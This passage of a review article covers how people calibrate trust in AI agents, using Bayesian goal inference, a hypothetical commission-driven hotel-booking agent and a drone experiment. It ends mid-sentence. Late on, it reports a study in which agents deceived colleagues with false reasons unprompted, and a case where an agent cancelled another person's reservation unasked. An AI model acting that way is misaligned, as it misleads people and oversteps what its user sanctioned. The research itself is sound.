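# Trust calibration in human-agent interaction: how reading an AI agent's goals and outcomes shapes reliance on it

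## Trust, reliance and the reading of an agent's goals

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how much the machine deserves that trust. Research on it began with automation in industry and transport. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) describes early studies in which people followed clearly wrong advice from computer-based decision aids, and several accidents in which operators disregarded information from their control systems. Both failures are now a concern with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person and choose many of the steps themselves. Anyone who uses an agent has to decide when to let it act and when to check its work or overrule it.

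Much of the research treats the decision to rely on a machine as a matter of how often it gets things right. In *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) object that a machine can perform reliably while pursuing goals its user does not share. Their objection belongs to a line of work based on the view that people rely on an agent well only if they also judge its goals correctly.

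A traveller might ask an AI agent to book a quiet hotel near the office, within a budget, for a work trip. The agent can search, pick a hotel and pay. The traveller can let it go ahead, ask to see the shortlist first, or stop using the agent and book by hand.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the result is uncertain and they could lose by it. This has become one of the standard definitions. A traveller who can cancel a booking for free and stay with a friend has little to lose, so they hardly need to trust the agent that made it.

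*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives an older definition from research on organisations. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that they will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Willingness is already close to a decision, and Lee and See wanted to separate trust more clearly from reliance. They borrowed a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is an attitude in this chain, and reliance is the behaviour. The traveller trusts the agent when they expect a decent room, and relies on it when they let it pay before they have checked the shortlist.

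Trust and reliance don't always move together. Lee and See note that operators may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because they have no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, point out that many programmers distrust the accuracy of AI coding tools but use them anyway. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) reviews one experiment in which assertive wording made people rely more on an AI without trusting it more, and another that found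 no direct effect of assertiveness on reliance.

A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do. Logs of what they did are also weak evidence of trust. Baltes and colleagues criticize several studies, with co-authors at Microsoft, Google and Amazon, for equating programmers' trust in an assistant with how readily they adopt it or accept its suggestions.

Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine. They argue that trust between people rests on good will and a response to commitments, and that a program has neither, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues answer that this leaves open the psychological question of whether people do trust AI, since they may treat AI systems as social agents whether or not they should. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

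### Calibration

Trustworthiness is the degree to which an agent merits trust on a given task. It is a property of the agent, not of the person who trusts it. Everett and colleagues warn against confusing it with perceived trustworthiness, which is a person's impression of the agent. Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's actual trustworthiness. For Zahedi and colleagues, this means that the probability a person assigns to the agent meeting some standard equals the actual probability that it will.

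A person can trust an agent more or less than it merits. Lee and See's example of over-trust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. An example of under-trust is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See also ask how closely trust follows differences in the agent's performance. A traveller may judge the agent's average performance correctly but not notice that it does well in large cities and badly in small towns.

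The test for reliance is narrower because it applies to one decision at a time. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measure reliance. They describe over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well without telling good advice from bad, and they do not call that appropriate reliance. Better calibration does not necessarily improve reliance. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped people match their confidence to its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

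These definitions are incomplete when an agent's goal is in question. Lee and See's diagram of calibration labels one axis "automation capability (trustworthiness)", as if the two were the same. That simplification is fair for an autopilot but can be badly wrong for a booking agent. If the agent steers travellers toward hotels that pay its operator, greater skill at steering makes it less trustworthy. Definitions of "right advice" also need to specify whom the advice is right for, since a recommendation can be right for the operator but wrong for the traveller. Over-reliance on such an agent therefore has to include following its advice when its goals do not warrant doing so, however competent the agent is.

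*Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* (2021) argues that some temporary over-trust is worthwhile because it yields information. The experimenters recruited 44 people for an investment game in which each player divided points among three programmed partners, which some players believed to be human. For 70 rounds the partners returned three times what they received, and after that players only broke even. Players then cut back on partners they had trusted and tried to build trust with ones they had neglected, although nothing in the partners' record justified it. The argument seems right for AI agents too, since a traveller who never lets a new agent book anything will not learn much about it. On this view, trust should become calibrated over many decisions but need not be right in each one.

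### Skill and goals

Two lists of what people judge when they assess trustworthiness dominate the literature. Mayer and colleagues name three qualities of the trusted party: ability (skill within some domain), benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive) and integrity (holding to principles that this person finds acceptable). Lee and See adapted the scheme to machines and sorted the information people use into performance (what the automation does and how well), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it).

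| Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | What the traveller would ask | Skill or goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | Performance | Does it find suitable rooms, and do the bookings go through? | Skill |
| Integrity | Process | How does it choose, and by what rules? | Some of each |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Whose interest does the choice serve? | Goal |

The middle row is hard to classify because a flawed process can reflect either an agent's lack of skill or its goal. An agent that never looks past the first page of search results has a flawed process because it lacks skill. If it hides paid placements from the traveller, that flaw is a clue to its goal.

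Mayer and colleagues argue that the three qualities can vary separately. In their example of a mentor, a manager knows the company thoroughly and has a spotless reputation, but has no particular attachment to a junior employee. The employee might not confess a mistake to this manager, who might use the information for the company's good at the employee's expense. Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from predictability. If a boss always punishes the bearer of bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they don't bring that boss bad news. People can therefore learn exactly what to expect from someone's long, consistent record and have good reason to avoid that person because of it.

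Purpose is difficult to apply when the trusted party is a machine. Lee and See held that automation "lacks intentionality" and carries only its designers' intentions, although they expected people to attribute motives to it as it grew more sophisticated and began to speak. A booking agent's purpose could be the developer's aim, the aim of the travel site that runs it, the traveller's instructions, or the goal the agent actually pursues in its behaviour, and these can all differ. The inferred goal is the traveller's belief about the goal the agent actually pursues. Goal alignment is the degree to which that actual goal fits what the traveller wants.

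People can form beliefs about a system's purpose before they have seen it perform. Lee and See cite a study in which operators read a description of what a system was for and began with high trust in its purpose. Trust in its dependability and predictability became important only later. Lee and See also suggest that trust based on understanding motives is less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone. They draw this from research on close personal relationships, so applying it to software is conjecture.

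Measures of trust have not kept up with these distinctions. Everett and colleagues separate performance trust from moral trust, which concerns whether a system seems ethical and sincere, and criticize researchers for often combining the two. One widely used questionnaire puts "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" into a single scale, so a higher total could come from either belief. This matters because the relative importance of performance and morality seems to differ between systems. Across 20 systems, Everett and colleagues report that performance was the stronger indicator of trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

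### Goal, action and outcome

The hotel case shows why a record of success may not be enough to establish an agent's goal. The goal is what the agent's choices tend to bring about, the action is the booking, and the outcome is what follows, mainly a bill and a good or bad night.

An agent might look for exactly what the traveller asked for and book a well-reviewed hotel on a quiet street, but at six in the morning a road crew starts drilling outside. The outcome is bad, even though the agent had the right goal and chose well given what anyone could have known. Another agent might favour one hotel chain because the chain pays the agent's operator a commission. If the chain's hotel happens to be quiet, close and cheap that week, the traveller sleeps well and the outcome is good, even though the agent was not pursuing the traveller's goal. A third agent might pursue the traveller's goal but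 misread a map and book a room across town, which is a failure of skill.

A traveller who judges the agent only by results will wrongly trust it less after the drilling and more after the commission-driven booking. As long as the chain's hotels are also the best available, a commission-driven agent and a faithful one will make the same bookings. Their bookings will differ once a better independent hotel has a room. Past success is a poor guide to what the agent will do then, because it comes from weeks when both goals led to the same hotel.

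A longer record of outcomes would give the traveller some evidence about the agent's goals. Over enough trips, in enough cities, the chain would turn up suspiciously often, and the traveller could learn the pattern without thinking about goals at all. But the traveller would learn it only after the bad bookings. Someone who guesses the goal early, from a commission notice or a single odd choice, can predict what the agent will do in a city where it has never booked before.

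### Mentalizing, and who does it

Psychologists call this kind of guess mentalizing, or theory of mind. It means explaining and predicting behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs and intentions. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) uses the two terms interchangeably and illustrates them with a classic test for children. A doll named Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. A child who can mentalize will say that Sally will look in the basket, because she still believes the marble is there.

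People can mentalize about a machine without deciding whether it has a mind or, strictly speaking, goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task, defends this practice because it is useful. An observer who infers an agent's goal from the first half of its run can predict the second half far better than one who does not, whatever is going on inside the agent.

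Mentalizing is not always useful. Gurney notes that very simple programs can cooperate and compete without anything like it, and that reasoning about what others think one thinks helps in unpredictable negotiations but can do harm in simple ones. By the same logic, a person does not need to reason about a thermostat's goals. Reading an agent's goals is most useful when the agent has real latitude and the user cannot see everything it knows.

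Studies of "theory of mind and trust" examine either how people model machines or how machines model people, and the two are easy to confuse. *The ATTUNE model for Artificial Trust Towards Human Operators* (Petousakis, Cangelosi and colleagues, 2024) is of the second kind. It describes a system that estimates how far a robot should trust its human operator, using measures such as the operator's attention and apparent navigational intent. Gurney writes that trust is "contingent on accurate mentalizing" in a paper about when machines should model other minds, and supports this with work on machines equipped to do so, although the phrase could also describe people modelling machines. A robot that reads people well may behave better and earn more trust as a result, but research on that effect does not show whether people rely on a robot more wisely when they read the robot well.

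### The claim in three parts

The claim that relying well on an agent depends on reading its goals correctly has three parts, and each could be true even if the next is false.

The claim that people infer goals for AI agents at all needs evidence. What people say is weak evidence, because they may say a system "wants" something only as a figure of speech. How people behave can also mislead. Gurney describes a task in which people respond faster when an on-screen figure shares their view of a scene, which researchers long took as a sign of automatic perspective-taking. The advantage remained when experimenters replaced the figure with an arrow. A convincing test has to keep superficial cues the same and show that people's predictions change with the goal that an agent's behaviour suggests.

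Another claim is that people's inferences about an agent's goals affect their reliance on it beyond what its success record explains. Testing this requires two agents with equal records but different apparent goals, such as the faithful booking agent and the commission-driven one before their choices diverge. If people delegate equally to both, the inferred goal isn't affecting reliance. The test must also measure what people do, because their reported trust may change without a change in reliance.

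The most demanding proposition is that accurate inferences make reliance more appropriate. People might constantly infer an agent's goals and act on those inferences, yet be wrong. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents which converse in natural language can produce confidence, warmth and apparent empathy whether or not they have demonstrated competence, and a user could easily mistake warmth for good intentions. People might also be right by luck. Baltes and colleagues borrow a distinction from philosophy between well-grounded trust, which fits the trustee, and justified trust, which rests on good evidence. A traveller who trusts a faithful agent because of its friendly tone has well-grounded trust but not justified trust, and will trust a commission-driven agent with the same tone just as much. To test the proposition, an experimenter has to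 know the agent's actual goal, ask people what they think it is, and check case by case whether those who got it right relied on the agent when that was appropriate and declined to when it wasn't.

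## Formal models of how goals and outcomes shape trust

Suppose two travellers have used the same booking agent for months. One keeps count of how often it found the right hotel. The other also considers what the agent is trying to do. Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate how much the two travellers' expectations of the agent should differ, and to identify when considering its goals makes the second traveller's judgement worse.

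### Inverse planning

Inverse planning is the reverse of choosing actions to reach a goal: it infers the goal from the actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, introduce the idea with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, and runs back the way she came. An onlooker looking for goals that would explain her movements might guess that she is behaving erratically, has changed her mind about where to go, or has finished one errand and is off to the next.

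The formal version assumes that agents tend to choose actions that reach their goals efficiently. An observer can then take each candidate goal in turn and ask how likely the agent would have been to act as it did if it had that goal. Bayes' rule combines the answer with how plausible the goal was to begin with:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

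The left side is the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the actions. On the right, the first term is the likelihood and the second is the prior. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer calculates the right side for every candidate goal and scales the results to add up to 1.

The likelihood comes from a model of planning. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, every step carries a small penalty until the agent reaches its goal, so the best plan is the shortest route. The modelled agent usually takes that route but sometimes strays. Its chance of choosing an action is proportional to exp(β × expected value), where β sets how reliably it picks the best move. The higher the β an observer assumes, the more strongly they will take a detour as evidence of another goal rather than noise. For someone using an AI agent, β is much like an estimate of the agent's skill.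 Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour therefore requires an assumption about its competence.

What an observer can infer from an action also depends on the surroundings. In one maze, objects A and B lie on the far side of a wall. If the wall is solid, the shortest route to either object is around its end, so the agent's first steps don't show which one it is heading for. If the wall has a gap that offers a shortcut to B, an agent that still goes around the end is probably not heading for B.

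Once the observer has a probability for each goal, they can predict what the agent will do next by averaging over the goals:

P(next actions | past actions) = sum over goals of P(next actions | goal) × P(goal | past actions)

This second step is the one that matters for trust, because someone deciding whether to rely on an agent needs to know how it will behave. People may reason in roughly this way, since 16 people who watched agents in these mazes made goal judgements that closely matched the model's output.

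### The hotel case in numbers

In the booking agent example, the environment is the hotels on offer and the action is the booking. Suppose an aligned agent picks the traveller's best hotel 90% of the time and otherwise misses it through ordinary error. A commission-driven agent does just as well when the best hotel pays commission, and much worse when it doesn't. The 90% figure is invented for illustration.

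| Chance of picking the traveller's best hotel | Best hotel pays commission | Best hotel pays none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned agent | 90% | 90% |
| Commission-driven agent | 90% | 20% |

The traveller starts out 80% sure that the agent is aligned. In the first week the best hotel pays commission, and the agent picks it:

P(aligned | right pick) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.8

The probability stays at 0.8 because both kinds of agent were equally likely to make that pick. A hundred more successes like this wouldn't change it, and neither would a failure, since both kinds also err equally often in such weeks. The traveller is in the same position as someone watching an agent walk round the solid wall.

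Now the best hotel is one that pays no commission, so the traveller's interest and the operator's conflict. A traveller who keeps both possibilities in mind expects the agent to succeed with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

A traveller who only counts successes expects a success rate of 0.9, the agent's record so far. If the agent is commission-driven, the true rate is 0.2, and both this traveller and the one who also considers the agent's goals trust it far too much. If the agent is aligned, the first traveller is exactly right and the second is slightly too cautious. Considering goals therefore improves calibration only modestly before the first conflict case.

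The difference becomes large once the agent makes a wrong pick in a conflict case:

P(aligned | wrong pick) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.24 = 1/3

The expected success in the next conflict case falls to 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.2, or about 0.43. For the traveller who counts successes, if the agent had been right 18 times out of 20, one more failure lowers the estimate only from 0.90 to 0.86.

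If the agent is commission-driven, 0.43 is the much better estimate. But an aligned agent also picks wrongly in one conflict case out of ten. After such a mistake its chance of success is still 0.9, so a traveller who expects 0.43 and goes back to booking by hand is under-trusting it, and the crude method of counting would give a more accurate estimate.

The under-trusting traveller has made no mistake in reasoning. Under these assumptions, a third of the agents that would make such a pick are aligned, and the average success rate across all of them in conflict cases is 43%. But each agent succeeds either 90% or 20% of the time in those cases, so the traveller's estimate is wrong for any individual agent even though it matches the average.

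More evidence would fix this. A right pick in a conflict case is 4.5 times as likely from an aligned agent as from a commission-driven one, so two in a row would raise the probability that the agent is aligned from 1/3 to 0.91 and the expected success to 0.84. But a traveller who stops using the agent after the first bad booking never sees those picks. *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* argues more generally that some over-trust is worthwhile because of the information it provides.

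Knowing which wrong hotel the agent chose would also help. Suppose that half of the hotels an aligned agent wrongly chooses pay commission, compared with 95% for a commission-driven agent. If the hotel pays commission, the probability of "aligned" drops from 0.8 to 0.21. If it pays none, the probability rises slightly, to 0.83, because a commission-driven agent would rarely make that mistake.

This analysis assumes that the traveller can recognise a conflict case. If they know only that one booking in five involves a conflict, but not which one, a commission-driven agent errs in 24% of bookings and an aligned agent in 10%. A single wrong pick then lowers the traveller's probability that the agent is aligned only to about 0.63. Knowing who pays commission is useful mainly because the traveller can then identify which bookings to learn from.

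The arithmetic also leaves out the agent's beliefs. An aligned agent may pass over the best hotel because an out-of-date page lists it as full. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a more recent form of inverse planning that covers such cases. In that version the agent forms beliefs from what it observes and acts on its beliefs and its goal together. The observer then infers both at once:

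P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(beliefs | what the agent could observe) × P(actions | beliefs, goal)

This formula is simplified; the full version also sums over possible states of the world and multiplies over time steps. It allows two competing explanations for a wrong pick. The agent may have wanted something else, or it may have wanted the right thing but been misinformed. A traveller who finds the out-of-date page has good reason to prefer the second explanation.

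### Calibrating trust in an agent's purpose

Early researchers did not need these formal models because they defined calibration by performance alone. Mehrotra and colleagues describe one early definition that compared a user's reliance with the system's reliability, and another from 1994 that compared trust with the automation's capability. Under either definition, a traveller who expects a commission-driven agent to succeed 90% of the time counts as well calibrated as long as the agent's interests happen to match the traveller's.

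Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, extend trust calibration from a system's skill to its purpose and process. Their main example is a worker who shares a floor with a manufacturing robot and trusts it not to hit them. If the designers meant the robot to avoid collisions, a worker who believes this has calibrated trust in its purpose, and one who doubts it under-trusts. If the designers didn't intend this, a worker who assumes they did over-trusts the robot's purpose and may get hurt. Process is separate from purpose because well-meaning designers may write algorithms that don't carry out their intention consistently. Performance is separate too, since a robot with the right algorithms may still lack the control to stop in time.

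In the hotel case, trust in purpose is the probability the traveller gives to "aligned". After the aligned agent's honest error, that probability fell from 0.8 to 1/3, when it should have been close to 1. The traveller's estimate of the agent's skill was still fine, because they knew that an aligned agent picks the right hotel nine times out of ten. Better accuracy figures would not correct the mistake about purpose unless they came from conflict cases.

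Lucas and colleagues also argue that workers tend to trust a machine's purpose early because they assume it was built to do good, even when its developers had selfish aims. Trust in another person's motives usually takes a long relationship to develop. If they are right, many users begin with a prior for "aligned" well above 0.8, and successes in cases where the interests coincide will never correct it. A traveller who starts at 0.95 still gives "aligned" a probability of 0.70 after a wrong pick in a conflict case.

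They also report that trust in machines often falls steeply after an error, which they attribute to the contrast with people's very high expectations. In the hotel calculation, trust falls steeply because an error can be evidence about a motive. The two explanations can be told apart because disappointed expectations should lower trust after any noticeable error, while suspicion about motives should lower it mainly after errors that benefited someone else.

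Psychologists have built related models for advice from people. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* gives a Bayesian model in which listeners consider what the speaker stands to gain, and participants in its experiment did become more vigilant when informants stood to benefit. A follow-up, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), examines how people combine an adviser's incentives with the adviser's intentions. These can differ for the booking agent. If its operator earns commission, the operator has an incentive to steer travellers, but the agent may not act on it. A commission notice should therefore lower the traveller's prior, and only the agent's choices in conflict cases can show whether the lower prior was warranted.

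Unlike a fixed destination in a maze, an aligned agent's goal depends on what somebody else wants. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extends inverse planning to such goals, making it possible to infer from an agent's actions whether it is trying to help or hinder another agent. This suggests that the traveller could test the booking agent by changing their requirements and seeing whether the bookings change to match. If they ask for a hotel with a gym and the agent keeps booking hotels without one from the same chain, it is probably serving something other than their wishes.

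Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Trust as Extended Control*, base their model of trust on active inference, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to keep surprise low. They treat a robot as an extension of the user's own ability to act. Trust is then the user's confidence about how the robot will respond to the user's actions, a feeling they call virtual control. They place benevolence and ability on two levels of one hierarchy, with the robot's high-level goals (benevolence) above its means of reaching them (ability). They consider the match between the user's goals and the robot's crucial to whether the user makes use of the robot.

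They also suggest boredom and surprise as possible markers of under- and over-reliance. Using these markers looks risky when the agent has a hidden goal. An agent that earns commission from a hotel chain won't surprise the user while the chain's hotels are also the best ones, and the user's confidence in it can grow in the meantime.

### When reading a goal is worth the effort

Working out an agent's goal takes time and attention, and the benefit depends on how often the agent's interests might conflict with the user's. If a commission-driven agent's interests conflict with the traveller's in one booking out of five, it is right 76% of the time overall, compared with 90% for an aligned agent. If the interests never conflict, both agents are right 90% of the time and the traveller loses nothing by ignoring the agent's goal.

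Gurney's 2026 causal model treats the general problem of when mentalizing is warranted. It is meant for AI systems that face another party in a conflict, so applying it to a person with a booking agent is an extrapolation. The model starts from four conditions: how complex the situation is, how unequally the parties are informed, whether the situation has an analytical solution, and how sophisticated the reasoner is. These conditions, together with signals that appear during the interaction, shape what the reasoner believes about the problem and about the other party. The reasoner should then engage in mentalizing if

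λ₁ × IA + λ₂ × (1 − AT) + λ₃ × |RS − 1| > θ

IA, information asymmetry, is how much the parties' knowledge differs. AT, accessible tractability, is high when the reasoner can work out the answer without considering anyone's mind. RS, relative sophistication, is the reasoner's own sophistication divided by their estimate of the other party's. The λs are weights and θ is a threshold.

IA is high if the agent can see commission rates that the traveller can't. AT is high if the traveller can check the agent's pick directly by sorting every hotel in town by price, distance and noise, and the agent's motives then hardly matter. Guessing the agent's goals is more useful in a large, unfamiliar city, where the traveller can't practically make that check.

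The formula doesn't quite match the reasoning behind it. Gurney describes information asymmetry (IA) as a necessary precondition, because without it there is nothing to mentalize about. But the formula adds its terms, so the other two can pass the threshold even when IA is zero. Gurney acknowledges this and leaves the choice between adding and multiplying to later simulation and experiments. Gurney also takes an RS value of 1 to mean accurate calibration, but a traveller who correctly believes that the agent is far better at searching will have a value well below 1. Gurney does not discuss this problem, which arises because RS measures how unequal the reasoner thinks the two parties are, whether or not the reasoner is right.

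After engaging, the reasoner decides whether to accept the result. A traveller might suspect a commission, find the signs too weak and drop the idea. In the model, a rejected suspicion still affects later intuitive judgements, although the paper doesn't specify how.

The model's final output is epistemic accuracy, or how well the reasoner's picture of the other party fits the facts. Gurney prefers this to behaviour as an outcome because people often act against what they know. In one of the paper's examples, an operator correctly understands an AI system's capabilities but overrides it anyway. The model might therefore explain when a traveller reads an agent correctly, but it doesn't predict whether they then rely on it appropriately. The model has not yet been simulated, and many of its equations specify only the direction of an effect.

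Gurney's remark that trust is "contingent on accurate mentalizing" rests on two works, and in both the machine does the mentalizing.

In *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) built an AI adviser for teams of three people searching for disaster victims in a simulated environment. The adviser estimated qualities of the team, such as its coordination and motivation, and chose when to congratulate a player or point out that a player had ignored a teammate's requests. Thirteen teams took part. The adviser's inputs included a measure of how much players trusted their teammates, but Pynadath and colleagues report no measure of whether players understood the adviser's goals or trusted the adviser itself. Teams that worked with it had the lowest mission scores of all the advised teams, though they had also tended to score lower on game skill beforehand.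 They had the best score for collective effort.

The other is Devin and Alami (2016), *An Implemented Theory of Mind to Improve Human-Robot Shared Plans Execution*. Elsewhere in the paper, Gurney says it showed that robots with a theory of mind communicate more efficiently and intrude less on what people are doing. That result is also about machines reading people, so the claim that trust depends on how well people read machines needs other support.

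### Whether simpler cues would do

People who behave as though they infer goals may be using a less demanding process. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes uses the term "submentalizing" for general-purpose processes whose results look like mentalizing. One example is a shift of attention, which an arrow can trigger as well as a human figure can. Gurney describes submentalizing as a distinct process that takes less effort than mentalizing and gives similar results under some conditions.

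Baker and colleagues anticipated a version of the objection. Alongside their planning models, they tested a simple rule that uses only the agent's last move and takes its goal to be whatever it just moved towards. They treat this rule as an extreme case of a model in which goals can change. If an agent can switch goals freely after every step, its earlier steps carry no information about its current goal. For many paths, the rule and the full model give the same answer. They differ on paths like the one past the gap in the wall, where the evidence about the agent's goal is a shortcut it did not take, which can't be inferred from its last move alone.

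The strongest alternative to modelling the booking agent's goals is to keep more detailed records of its bookings. A traveller could keep two tallies, one for weeks when the best hotel pays commission and one for weeks when it doesn't. With enough bookings, the tallies would approach 90% and 20%, and the traveller would know as much about hotel bookings as they could learn from the goal model.

This argument is strong when the task repeats and mistakes do little harm, but weaker in new situations. For example, the tallies contain nothing about flights, while someone who has concluded that the agent chases commission will expect it to favour airlines that pay it. The traveller could also have divided the record by city, season or price, and probably chose commission because they already suspected a motive.

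The objection succeeds on one point: the models that Baker and colleagues tested attribute goals but no separate beliefs, because they assume that the agent sees its whole environment. Their design comes from the "teleological stance", a proposal that infants need only a goal, an action and the physical constraints to make sense of a movement. Reading a booking agent's goal may also need much less than a full theory of its mind. The traveller has to consider the agent's beliefs when the two have different information, as with the out-of-date page.

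### Whether an AI agent has goals to read

A more basic objection is that a program has no goals to infer. If so, a person can rely on it or trust the people who made it, but can't be right or wrong about what it wants. Lucas and colleagues accept a version of this objection from Lee and See, and hold that users judge what a machine "would" intend from what they think its developers intend.

The hotel calculation doesn't depend on whether the agent really has goals. "Aligned" and "commission-driven" are labels for two patterns of choice, each a row in a table. A sceptic could rename them "policy 1" and "policy 2" without changing any of the numbers. Describing the agent in terms of goals is an example of Dennett's intentional stance. As Baker and colleagues present it, the stance rests on expecting a system to choose the actions that best achieve its desires, given its beliefs. Someone playing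 chess against a computer takes this stance when they look for its strongest reply, since they can't hope to trace its code.

Treating a system as goal-directed is useful only if its behaviour is in fact organised around a goal. If a program books whichever hotel comes first in the alphabet, an observer who considers only "aligned" and "commission-driven" will settle on one of them and be wrong. Participants in the maze experiment did not face this problem, because the instructions told them that they were watching intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. The remedy is to add "no relevant goal" to the hypotheses, and Baker and colleagues suggest extending their framework to infer whether something is an intentional agent at all.

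Trusting an agent's makers is sensible when the agent does what they intended, but modern agents give people reason to doubt that this always holds. *Trilemma* recounts a case from August 2026 in which a user asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and the agent cancelled another member's reservation to do so, which the user had not asked for. In the study's own simulated company, personal agents were given only a broad instruction to staff a project. They found private messages showing that their employee wanted to avoid a certain colleague. Of 135 agents based on openly available models that acted on this preference, 107 gave colleagues false or misleading reasons, although nobody had told them to deceive. Someone who knew only the instructions, or only the good intentions of the people who wrote them, would have predicted these agents' behavior poorly.

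Researchers disagree about whether to define deception by what the deceiver intends. *Trilemma* uses a behavioural definition, "without reference to intent", under which an agent attempts to deceive another if it systematically tries to cause it to believe something false. The paper leaves out intent partly because a model's written reasoning does not always faithfully record what drives its behaviour. It adds that doubts about intent do not reduce the impact of what agents do. For example, a traveller who ends up in the wrong hotel faces the same bill whether or not the agent wanted the commission.

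Even this cautious definition keeps the part of the intentional stance that matters for trust, because in the study "systematically" means in a goal-directed way rather than at random. The dispute is therefore mostly about what produces the pattern, and a user can make predictions from the pattern whichever side is right. The sceptic has a stronger case about benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' sense, which requires the trusted party to want the other's good. No record of bookings could show that a program cares about a traveller, and the models above don't require it to care.

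### What only data on people can settle

The figures in the hotel case are arbitrary, and the conclusions depend on them. If the traveller's prior that the agent is aligned were 0.95 instead of 0.8, they would still think it was probably aligned after one wrong pick. Researchers would have to measure what priors people hold, how much error they expect from an aligned agent, and whether they notice when a booking involves a conflict of interest.

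A model of ideal reasoning also does not show that people reason that way. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which a Bayesian model with a theory of the adviser's mind best explained how people weigh advice. It also cites a finding that listeners are not vigilant about speakers who anticipate and exploit how their words will be interpreted. The simple hotel model does not account for such behaviour either, because it assumes that the agent books as if nobody were drawing conclusions from its choices. A misaligned agent that chose honestly whenever the traveller was likely to check would get the same credit as an aligned one.

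Choices alone are also ambiguous. A traveller who goes back to booking by hand after one bad hotel may have decided that the agent serves someone else, that it is incompetent, or that using it takes too much effort. Inverse planning can account for the first explanation by adjusting the goal and the second by adjusting β, so it would fit the same behaviour either way. Distinguishing between them requires experiments that vary an agent's goal and its success rate independently.

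## Experiments that vary an agent's goals and skill separately

To test whether people respond to an agent's goals as well as its skill, an experimenter needs agents that differ in one but not the other. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) built four software agents, each steering a simulated drone, to cover every combination of high or low skill and high or low appetite for risk. They recruited 400 people online, gave each person one of the four drones, and asked them each round whether to let it decide where to fly.

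### Four drones

The drone's first job was to find targets by photographing them. Each round offered two locations that differed in weather and number of targets. A high-skill drone always succeeded in clear weather, 83% of the time in rain, and 66% of the time in a thunderstorm. A low-skill drone succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms.

What the paper calls the drone's "intention" was its attitude to risk. Xie and colleagues set it with a formula from economics, in which an outcome of o points has the value

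U(o) = (1 − e^(−αo)) / α

and the drone picks the location with the highest expected value. The cautious drones had α = 0.8 and the risk-taking ones α = −0.2. Offered a certain 3 points or an even chance of 5, a risk-taking drone would gamble, although the gamble is worth only 2.5 points on average. A cautious drone would take the 3 points, and would still take them if the alternative were an even chance of 100.

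"Intention" here means the drone's risk preference, not good or ill will. No drone aimed to help or harm the participant, and none worked for anyone else. Risk preference is still a goal that matters for delegation, because it determines what the drone attempts and can differ from what the participant wants. For example, someone who only wants the most points on average would sometimes disagree with both kinds of drone.

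In each round, participants said which location they would choose, predicted the drone's choice and guessed whether it would succeed. They then either left the decision to the drone or gave up three points to take over. After seeing the outcome, they rated the drone's skill, its appetite for risk and their trust in it.

After five rounds of the search, participants moved on to two new tasks. Mapping needed the same photographic skill, but the weather was the same at both locations and the choice was between wide coverage and high accuracy. Fire-fighting needed a different skill but again offered a safer and a riskier option. Participants saw no outcomes in these tasks, so they had to use what they had learned from the search. Half of the 400 participants believed that another person was steering the drone, though software made every choice. The main analyses use the other 200, who knew they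 were working with a robot.

### How well people read the drones

Participants noticed both differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the skill of the high-skill drones at 0.52 on average and that of the low-skill drones at 0.29. They rated the risk-taking drones' appetite for risk at 0.66 and the cautious drones' at 0.42. At the end they chose which of four descriptions fitted their drone. The 200 people in the robot group answered as follows:

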